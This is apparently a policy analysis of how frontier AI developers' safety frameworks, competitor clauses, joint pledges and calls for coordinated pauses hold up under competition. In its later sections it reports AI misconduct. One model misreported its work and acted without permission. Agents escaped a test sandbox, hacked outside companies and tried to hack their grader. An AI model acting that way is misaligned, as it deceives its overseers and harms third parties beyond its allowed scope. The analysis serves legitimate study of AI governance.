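OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the first well-known promise that depends on a competitor's progress, and keeping it would have made the company more cautious. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

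In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that feels no enmity towards its rivals has no reason to cut its precautions. In these terms, OpenAI was promising to feel no enmity towards a careful rival. But it kept the right to decide which projects were careful enough and how close they were to building AGI, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". A company that was in the lead or distrusted its rivals would never have had to act on the promise.

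In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of principles for OpenAI that did not repeat the promise. Euronews (2026) reported the omission and noted that OpenAI was by then competing heavily with several rivals, including Anthropic. Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He predicted cooperation but did not specify what would trigger it or commit OpenAI to giving way. He also promised openness about when, how and why the company's principles change, but gave no reason for omitting the promise.

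By then OpenAI had added a very different provision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so under the framework, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

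OpenAI was not the first. The table shows the operative words in six companies' policies, as Williams and colleagues collected them.

| Company and version | Operative words | How a rival matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024, kept in May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Rivals decline to adopt similar protocols |
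| OpenAI, April 2025 | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | the harm "would not occur without this particular model" | Another model that enables the same harm can keep Meta's below the threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "marginal capability uplift" over "currently available open-weights models" | Rivals' open models count as part of the baseline |
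| Amazon, February 2025 | uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Rivals' models may count as existing tools |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI let a rival's conduct affect how they handle a dangerous model. Under the policies of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, a rival's model can affect whether the company classes its own as dangerous. Meta's wording may be more permissive. Read literally, it implies that if two companies had each released a model that could guide the same attack, neither model would be essential to the attack, so neither would be classed as critical. Meta would not have to announce that it was lowering a safeguard, because the safeguard would never have applied. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

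Google DeepMind softened its wording in September 2025 by removing the sentence in the table, but it still described its security recommendations as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. It may relax them for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, and said there that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. It announced in August that it would revise the framework, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that it was still writing rules for its new training safeguards on September 28.

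Anthropic's policy changed the most. The original version of September 2023 let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent, and only after consulting the government. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with the broader clause in the table, which required neither an emergency nor a consultation, although the company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

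In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its most demanding promise, a unilateral commitment to pause, with a conditional one. Until then, the company had to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, with an exception that depended on what rivals did. The new policy separated the measures Anthropic would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take.

### Why a careful company might lower its safeguards

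The argument for these policies is that one company pausing alone would slow AI development very little. Suppose the most careful of five developers stops training. Its customers and researchers move to the other four, which take less care, and the frontier advances at nearly the same speed. The careful company no longer does safety research on the newest models, and it probably loses some of its influence over what governments require.

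Anthropic and OpenAI make a narrower argument in their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic reasons that if a rival has already released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would be "small". OpenAI adds that the rival's release would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. Neither company mentions losing customers, but Williams and colleagues suspect that competitive disadvantage is still a concern, since safeguards take money and time.

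The effect of a competitor clause on safety depends partly on how rivals respond to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, each firm holds back because the other would start racing if it did not. A competitor clause could work as a similar threat, because a company that cuts its safeguards to gain an advantage should expect others to cut theirs, which would end the advantage. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious firm makes its rivals more careful only if they are certain it will stay cautious. A competitor clause removes that certainty by letting the company relax its safeguards.

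Fudenberg and Koh's mechanism requires each firm to see what the other is doing, but Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can see enough. Before using the clause, a company would first have to establish that a rival's model has crossed a threshold, which companies struggle to do even for their own models. Rivals' published results may be incomplete, or exaggerated for publicity. The company would then have to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. Some safeguards are secret, and others don't show in a model's behaviour. A company under pressure also has a motive to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'. The frameworks do not explain how companies would deal with these problems.

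The remaining step is to show that lowering the safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk, which depends on the kind of harm. If one model will already help a terrorist with a biological weapon, a second may add little risk, but only if the terrorist knows about the first, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone. The terrorist may also try the most famous model before the most dangerous one.

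By contrast, the harm from accidents, such as a model giving harmful medical advice or encouraging a suicide attempt, grows with the number of people who use such models, whatever other companies have released. Similarly, if one risky model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, a second can roughly double the chance that at least one escapes, and escaped systems might make each other more dangerous.

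Suppose five developers each release a model that adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and each calls its own share negligible. Together they add 1.5 points, which a regulator might have refused to allow in a single decision. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

The companies reply that the risks their models add may overlap. If any one of the five models could help the same terrorist build the same weapon, the total risk may stay close to the 0.3 points that one model adds. The four later developers would then be right that they had added almost nothing. This reply is fair for some kinds of misuse, but not for accidents and loss of control, where each model is a separate chance of disaster and the total is close to 1.5 points.

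Even where the reply holds, the five companies could remove the 0.3 points by all restoring their safeguards, but none can do so alone because the terrorist would use another model. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its own restraint would make no difference, and the danger remains. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Precautions at any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, yet courts in some countries would hold every mine liable. They suggest that an AI company could face a similar claim, and that its position would be worse if it had recognised a risk, protected against it and then removed the protection because of a competitor.

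OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, but the minimum this sets depends on the least careful competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 out of 100 and a rival's scored 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still meet this condition. The requirement not to raise overall risk might prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the risk had risen. Fortune (2025) reported on criticism of the clause.

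The competitor clause is only one source of OpenAI's discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the revision, praises the framework's clearer structure and its attention to risks from models used inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. A company with that much discretion may never need a competitor clause, since it can judge a weak safeguard sufficient and proceed.

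### Whether competition always wins

Some evidence fits the cynical view that developers keep safety policies only until they become burdensome. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Fortune reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision also changed testing for the ability to spread disinformation from a requirement to something the company would consider. Counting the missing charter promise and Anthropic's February 2026 change, the two developers best known for talking about safety had both given up commitments they made when they had less to lose.

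The timing doesn't prove that competition was the cause. A company may test faster because it has automated the work, or drop a test because it no longer thinks the danger is severe. The competitor clauses and Anthropic's change are stronger evidence, because in those cases the companies themselves cited rivals' conduct as part of their reasoning.

Anthropic's change drew the most public criticism. On November 18, 2026, shortly before the company listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned pause commitment. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark, and that they ranged from safety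 researchers to people who want faster AI development. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Such a mixed group probably signed for different reasons, and the number of signatures doesn't show whether the old policy made anyone safer. The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's best defence is that a company can consistently believe the race is dangerous, call for everyone to slow down, as its chief executive Dario Amodei had done in September, and still refuse to stop alone. This position, like the behaviour of the labs that ignored the 2023 call for a pause, fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt with little trust equally well.

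Three decisions in 2026 went the other way. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. It gave up whatever revenue a general release would have brought in the meantime, though the loss is hard to see in its accounts because its revenue was growing so quickly. A company also risks less by waiting when its rivals have nothing comparable to sell. This matches the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is.

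In August, OpenAI paused some of its training. A cyberattack involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had led it to tighten control over the models in its research systems, and on August 7 it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at that point, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which adds that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

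OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial pause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it ran smaller tests. Many other Astra experiments had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Some Astra training continued where the new standards were already met.

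OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. It does give a figure for its ongoing monitoring. The automated systems that now watch its models for data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour need roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models themselves. A less careful rival that skips this monitoring can use that computing power for research or customers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)*, a summary of a November 30 post by OpenAI's leaders, reports that the company thinks the pause hurt it competitively and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground.

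The immediate commercial damage seems to have been small, because customers waited, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by September 11. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was so heavy that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

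Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to the Wall Street Journal report by Zeff (2026), *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor on two tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was more often dishonest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who wanted development to be safe both inside the company and after release.

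OpenAI lost the benefit of its work on GPT-6.1 and some weeks at the front of the market. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, with more demand than it could easily serve, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. GPT-6.1's faults would also have made it harder to sell, since few businesses want to hand a long task to a system that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A model that was honest and obedient with its customers but very useful to bioterrorists would have been a harder test, because holding it back would have hurt the company while mostly benefiting strangers.

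These decisions refute the claim that competition always overrides safety. Each concerned particular models or training runs, and there is no sign that any of them made the company fall behind the frontier. The commitments that companies removed or weakened were open-ended promises to help a rival finish first or to stop for as long as safety required. On this evidence, a company can accept a delay of weeks despite competition, and perhaps months if it has a clear lead. Nobody has yet shown that a developer will accept a long pause while an equal rival keeps going.

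### Whether rivals copy a careful company

Supporters of unilateral commitments hope that when one company adopts a policy, all the others will copy it. Williams and colleagues mention reasons why copying could benefit a company. A reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and talented staff, and a company that acts early will be better prepared for regulation and may have more influence over it. The company also has some protection if something goes wrong.

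Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed before the end of the year. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had a framework, including xAI, Nvidia, Cohere and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Imitation alone cannot explain why companies published safety frameworks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Three of the six large American developers with frameworks published theirs that February. Anthropic and OpenAI had already shown that such a document was possible, which probably made the promise easier for governments to request and for companies to make. But the public deadline seems to have influenced the later companies more than Anthropic's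 example had in the preceding year and a half.

The list also included none of the six main Chinese developers, although competition with them is the strongest. They release the kind of open models that Microsoft counts in its baseline and that could, if they became dangerous enough, give Anthropic or OpenAI grounds to lower a safeguard.

Exceptions based on competitors' behavior have also spread among companies. Anthropic introduced its broad competitor clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind added a provision about rivals in February 2025, and OpenAI added one in April 2025. The exception took six months to reach all three companies, compared with eight months for the original safety framework. The companies may have copied one another, or they may have reached the idea separately because they faced the same pressure.

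## Safety pledges that competing companies sign together

A company that adopts a safety policy alone has to guess what its rivals will do. A joint pledge should remove some of the guesswork, because if every serious rival signs the same text, signing puts no company at a disadvantage. But each company can still gain by signing and then not doing the work it promised.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company whose rival keeps the pledge gets 3 points for keeping it too and 4 for breaking it. Suppose outsiders discover a breach with probability *q*, and the company then loses customers, staff and goodwill worth *F* points. The company does better by keeping the pledge only if *qF* is greater than 1. If outsiders discover half of all breaches, the loss has to be more than 2 points. If they discover only one in ten, it has to be more than 10. In a stag hunt, a company whose rival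 keeps the pledge gets 2 points for breaking it instead of 3 for keeping it, so no penalty is needed and each signer only needs to be confident that the others will keep the pledge.

Between 2023 and 2026, frontier developers had four main pledges of this kind to sign.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first of these pledges, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024.

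The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises the companies made. They would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, share information about risks, protect their model weights, and help outsiders report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises took effect immediately and carried no penalty for breaking them. Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

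The companies had a reason to sign besides safety. *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines* notes that demands for regulation were growing, so firms could accept voluntary limits while trying to influence the compulsory ones. The White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

The first version also treated leaders and followers differently. It covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it let a company that was catching up release a model as strong as GPT-4 without keeping any of the promises, while the leader's next model had to meet them all. For the September signers, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

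In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

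The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. The average scores for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
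| Help outsiders report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with government | 12.5% |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the pledge | 12.5% |

Companies scored highest on the commitments they would probably have met anyway. Describing a model's abilities advertises it, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this. The score for marking content is high partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. Protecting model weights costs money and wins few customers, and 11 companies showed no evidence of doing it.

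The low security score may exaggerate the neglect, since a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, so a company could have kept some of the others without publishing proof. In the simple model above, *q* was low because outsiders could not tell a company that broke a promise from one that kept it quietly.

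Competition does not explain the ranking of companies very well. The six top scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they included the fiercest rivals. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. If rivalry alone reduced compliance, they should have scored lowest. But they were also larger and more closely watched, and the promises suited them better than they suited companies that did little model development. The study cannot separate these influences or show which practices the pledge caused.

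### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists most of the large American developers among them, along with Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Zhipu's signature mattered because the 2023 pledge had covered no Chinese company. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

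The signers promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports. The second promise could in principle stop a company from developing or deploying a model, which nothing in the 2023 text could do. But each company chose its own threshold for unacceptable risk and judged whether a model had crossed it, and the commitments carried no penalty.

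An earlier agreement gave reason to doubt such promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the agreed access by late April 2024.

Signatories have a better record on publishing safety frameworks. Of the thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025, all but the Shanghai AI Laboratory had signed the commitments at Seoul or joined later. Zhipu had also signed but still had not published a framework eight months after the deadline. Most of the large developers kept this promise, probably because it had a deadline and required a published document, which made it easy to check.

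The frameworks were weaker than the companies had promised. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. The companies generally did not specify the capability at which they would pause development. These scores measure the documents against good practice in other industries, so they are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who assessed whether companies had done what they said they would.

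Within a year of signing the Seoul pledge, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all added their provisions for a rival taking fewer precautions, even though their main American rivals had signed the same pledge. They may have been thinking of companies that had not signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Either way, the pledge did not give them enough confidence to make their own limits unconditional.

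### The European code of practice of 2025

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, differs from the other pledges because the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of such models whether or not they sign the code. Signing is a recognised way for a company to show that it meets those duties, but a company that refuses can show this by other means.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Its signers must assess severe risks, in many cases bring in independent evaluators, report serious incidents, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. As at Seoul, the company makes this judgment first, but under the code a regulator can examine its reasoning.

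Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Signers could expect less paperwork and more legal certainty.

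The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent would be about $2 billion if its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 were annualized. Much of the evidence about compliance goes to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot easily score compliance with the code as Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 promises.

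Meta signed the pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026, none of which carried a penalty, but refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which is backed by fines under the AI Act. This fits the suspicion that companies sign only pledges they can break without penalty, although five of Meta's largest American competitors accepted the code in full. Refusing let Meta avoid little more than the code's particular methods, because the company still had to comply with the AI Act. Legal backing therefore also reduces the advantage a company gains by refusing to sign.

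### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company leaders who signed as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk of SpaceX.

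*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord. A company sets up controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor also assesses the controls, and a committee of the company's board receives all their reports. The companies should also prevent their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed that models had done so during tests.

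The idea for the accord came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg, himself one of the competitors, wrote and circulated the first draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. A text that rivals can settle within about a week is unlikely to contain much that any of them would find burdensome, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

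Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. He also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies had a practical interest in that confidence because local opposition to their data centres was growing and congressional elections were weeks away. Amodei was more guarded and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

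The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House published the dates below, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
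| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has formed a team or hired an auditor. They are much less useful for judging whether the controls work, because the audit itself has no deadline. Companies will have little compliance to show before the first deadline passes.

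### Whether any of this slows a company down

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, safety chapter, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to halt a model | None | Company cannot keep risk below its own threshold | Company judges the risk unacceptable | None stated |
| Outside checks | Some testing by independent experts | Company decides how to involve outsiders | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; AI Office | Auditor of the company's controls |
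| Who sees the results | The public, for capabilities and limits | The public, for the framework | Mainly the AI Office | A committee of the company's board |
| Deadline | Immediate | February 2025 for frameworks | Dates in the AI Act | December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Penalty | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | None |

The pledges grew stronger from 2023 to 2025, then weaker in the ways that matter most to competition. The accord has no condition under which a company must stop, and it lacks the public reporting promised in 2023. However, while the 2023 promises mostly concerned release, the accord also covers training and makes a committee of directors responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. A board that took this seriously could delay a model until engineers had fixed it, though the accord does not require this.

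Monitoring could also slow a company by using its computing power, as OpenAI's monitoring does. The accord lets each company set its own minimum standards, so a signer could comply while monitoring its models far less than OpenAI does. The pledge therefore does little to equalise the burden of safety between rivals, which was the main reason to make it jointly. Common standards could change this, and the signers agreed to meet regularly to develop them.

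### Enforcement and speed

Trump called the voluntary AI safety accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight goes. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, wants legal liability, regulation and a change to the AI race itself, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

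The accord may have slightly more force than its text suggests. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees it, and the commission can already take action against companies that deceive the public. A signer that announced an audit and never held one would be taking a legal risk, though one that hired an undemanding auditor probably would not. In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but such a warning does not create a penalty.

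The best argument for the accord is its speed. It went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, and its first deadlines fall three months later. The European code took most of a year to draft, and the power to impose fines came a year after that. An international agreement would probably take even longer. During Xi's visit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do more because America was leading. If dangerous models arrive within a year or two, modest controls in January may be more useful than strict ones that come too late.

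This argument is sound as long as the pledge does not replace the stronger measure. Companies can hire auditors while governments negotiate, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its steps might later become law. Earlier pledges had different results. After the 2023 commitments, President Biden issued the promised executive order, but Trump rescinded it, and the commitments remained in place with nobody assigned to monitor them. The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul proved more useful, because California and the European Union later built legal requirements around similar documents.

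Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a pledge, each company publish a report on what it has done to keep each promise. This would cost little and need neither a regulator nor a treaty. Under the accord, the reports would be due at the end of March 2027. Companies could then see whether their rivals had done the work, and a company that had not would find it harder to hide that. But the accord requires no such report, and its auditors answer to the boards of the companies they audit.

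## Calls by AI companies for a joint slowdown, and the antitrust problem

The White House Accord does not require developers to slow down under any conditions. Yet two of its signatories, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, had publicly supported slower development 17 days earlier, as had Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They wanted a limit on all the leading developers at once. The industry had ignored a call for such a limit in 2023, and US law may prevent companies from arranging one among themselves.

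### From the 2023 letter to Anthropic's conditional offer

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Musk signed it, and less than four months later he announced his own new AI company, xAI.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents, deceive people to any great extent or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. He thinks that current models do show what can go wrong, and that one or two more years of research before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

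On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Its reason was the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic did not think this had happened yet, but Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code.

The company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. As Felstead describes the proposal, well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

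Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitment to pause four months earlier, and this offer was roughly the conditional commitment that might replace it. But the company worded the offer as an expectation, and it depended on verification that did not exist. The offer therefore committed Anthropic to very little, and even a developer that planned to race regardless of what its rivals did could have made it.

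### The Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, according to Axios. They had reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

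The incident changed some minds. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that before the incident he would have considered a forced slowdown premature. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix severe problems with its models. This was a small shift for him, because he had long wanted governments and companies to prepare for a slowdown.

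A week after the disclosure, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical tools and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

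The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. Mowshowitz reproduces an early breakdown by company, which takes employee numbers from LinkedIn. It shows 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8 percent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9 percent). A substantial number also came from Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the only large American developer missing.

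Only about 4 percent of the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but the signers included people with influence over the speed of development. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, although OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

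Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording made such wide support possible, since people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought it was far too soft. He compared the opening to bridge engineers promoting better commutes while experts disagreed about whether the bridge would collapse.

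John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because he hoped the statement would create common knowledge, which in game theory means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it too. This reason fits the stag hunt, in which a company that privately wants to slow down may still race because it thinks its rivals don't want to. A public list of names from rival companies makes that mistake less likely.

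### The essay of September 12 and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting every developer to improve its models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he did not think the industry could treat the Hugging Face incident as one company's failure.

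Under the pacing Amodei proposed, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan began with "embedded evaluators" from an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models. These evaluators would have ongoing access to a developer, much like its own employees. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

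Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. This did not oblige it to slow down, but Fudenberg and Koh suggest that this kind of openness about internal progress could help rivals pace each other.

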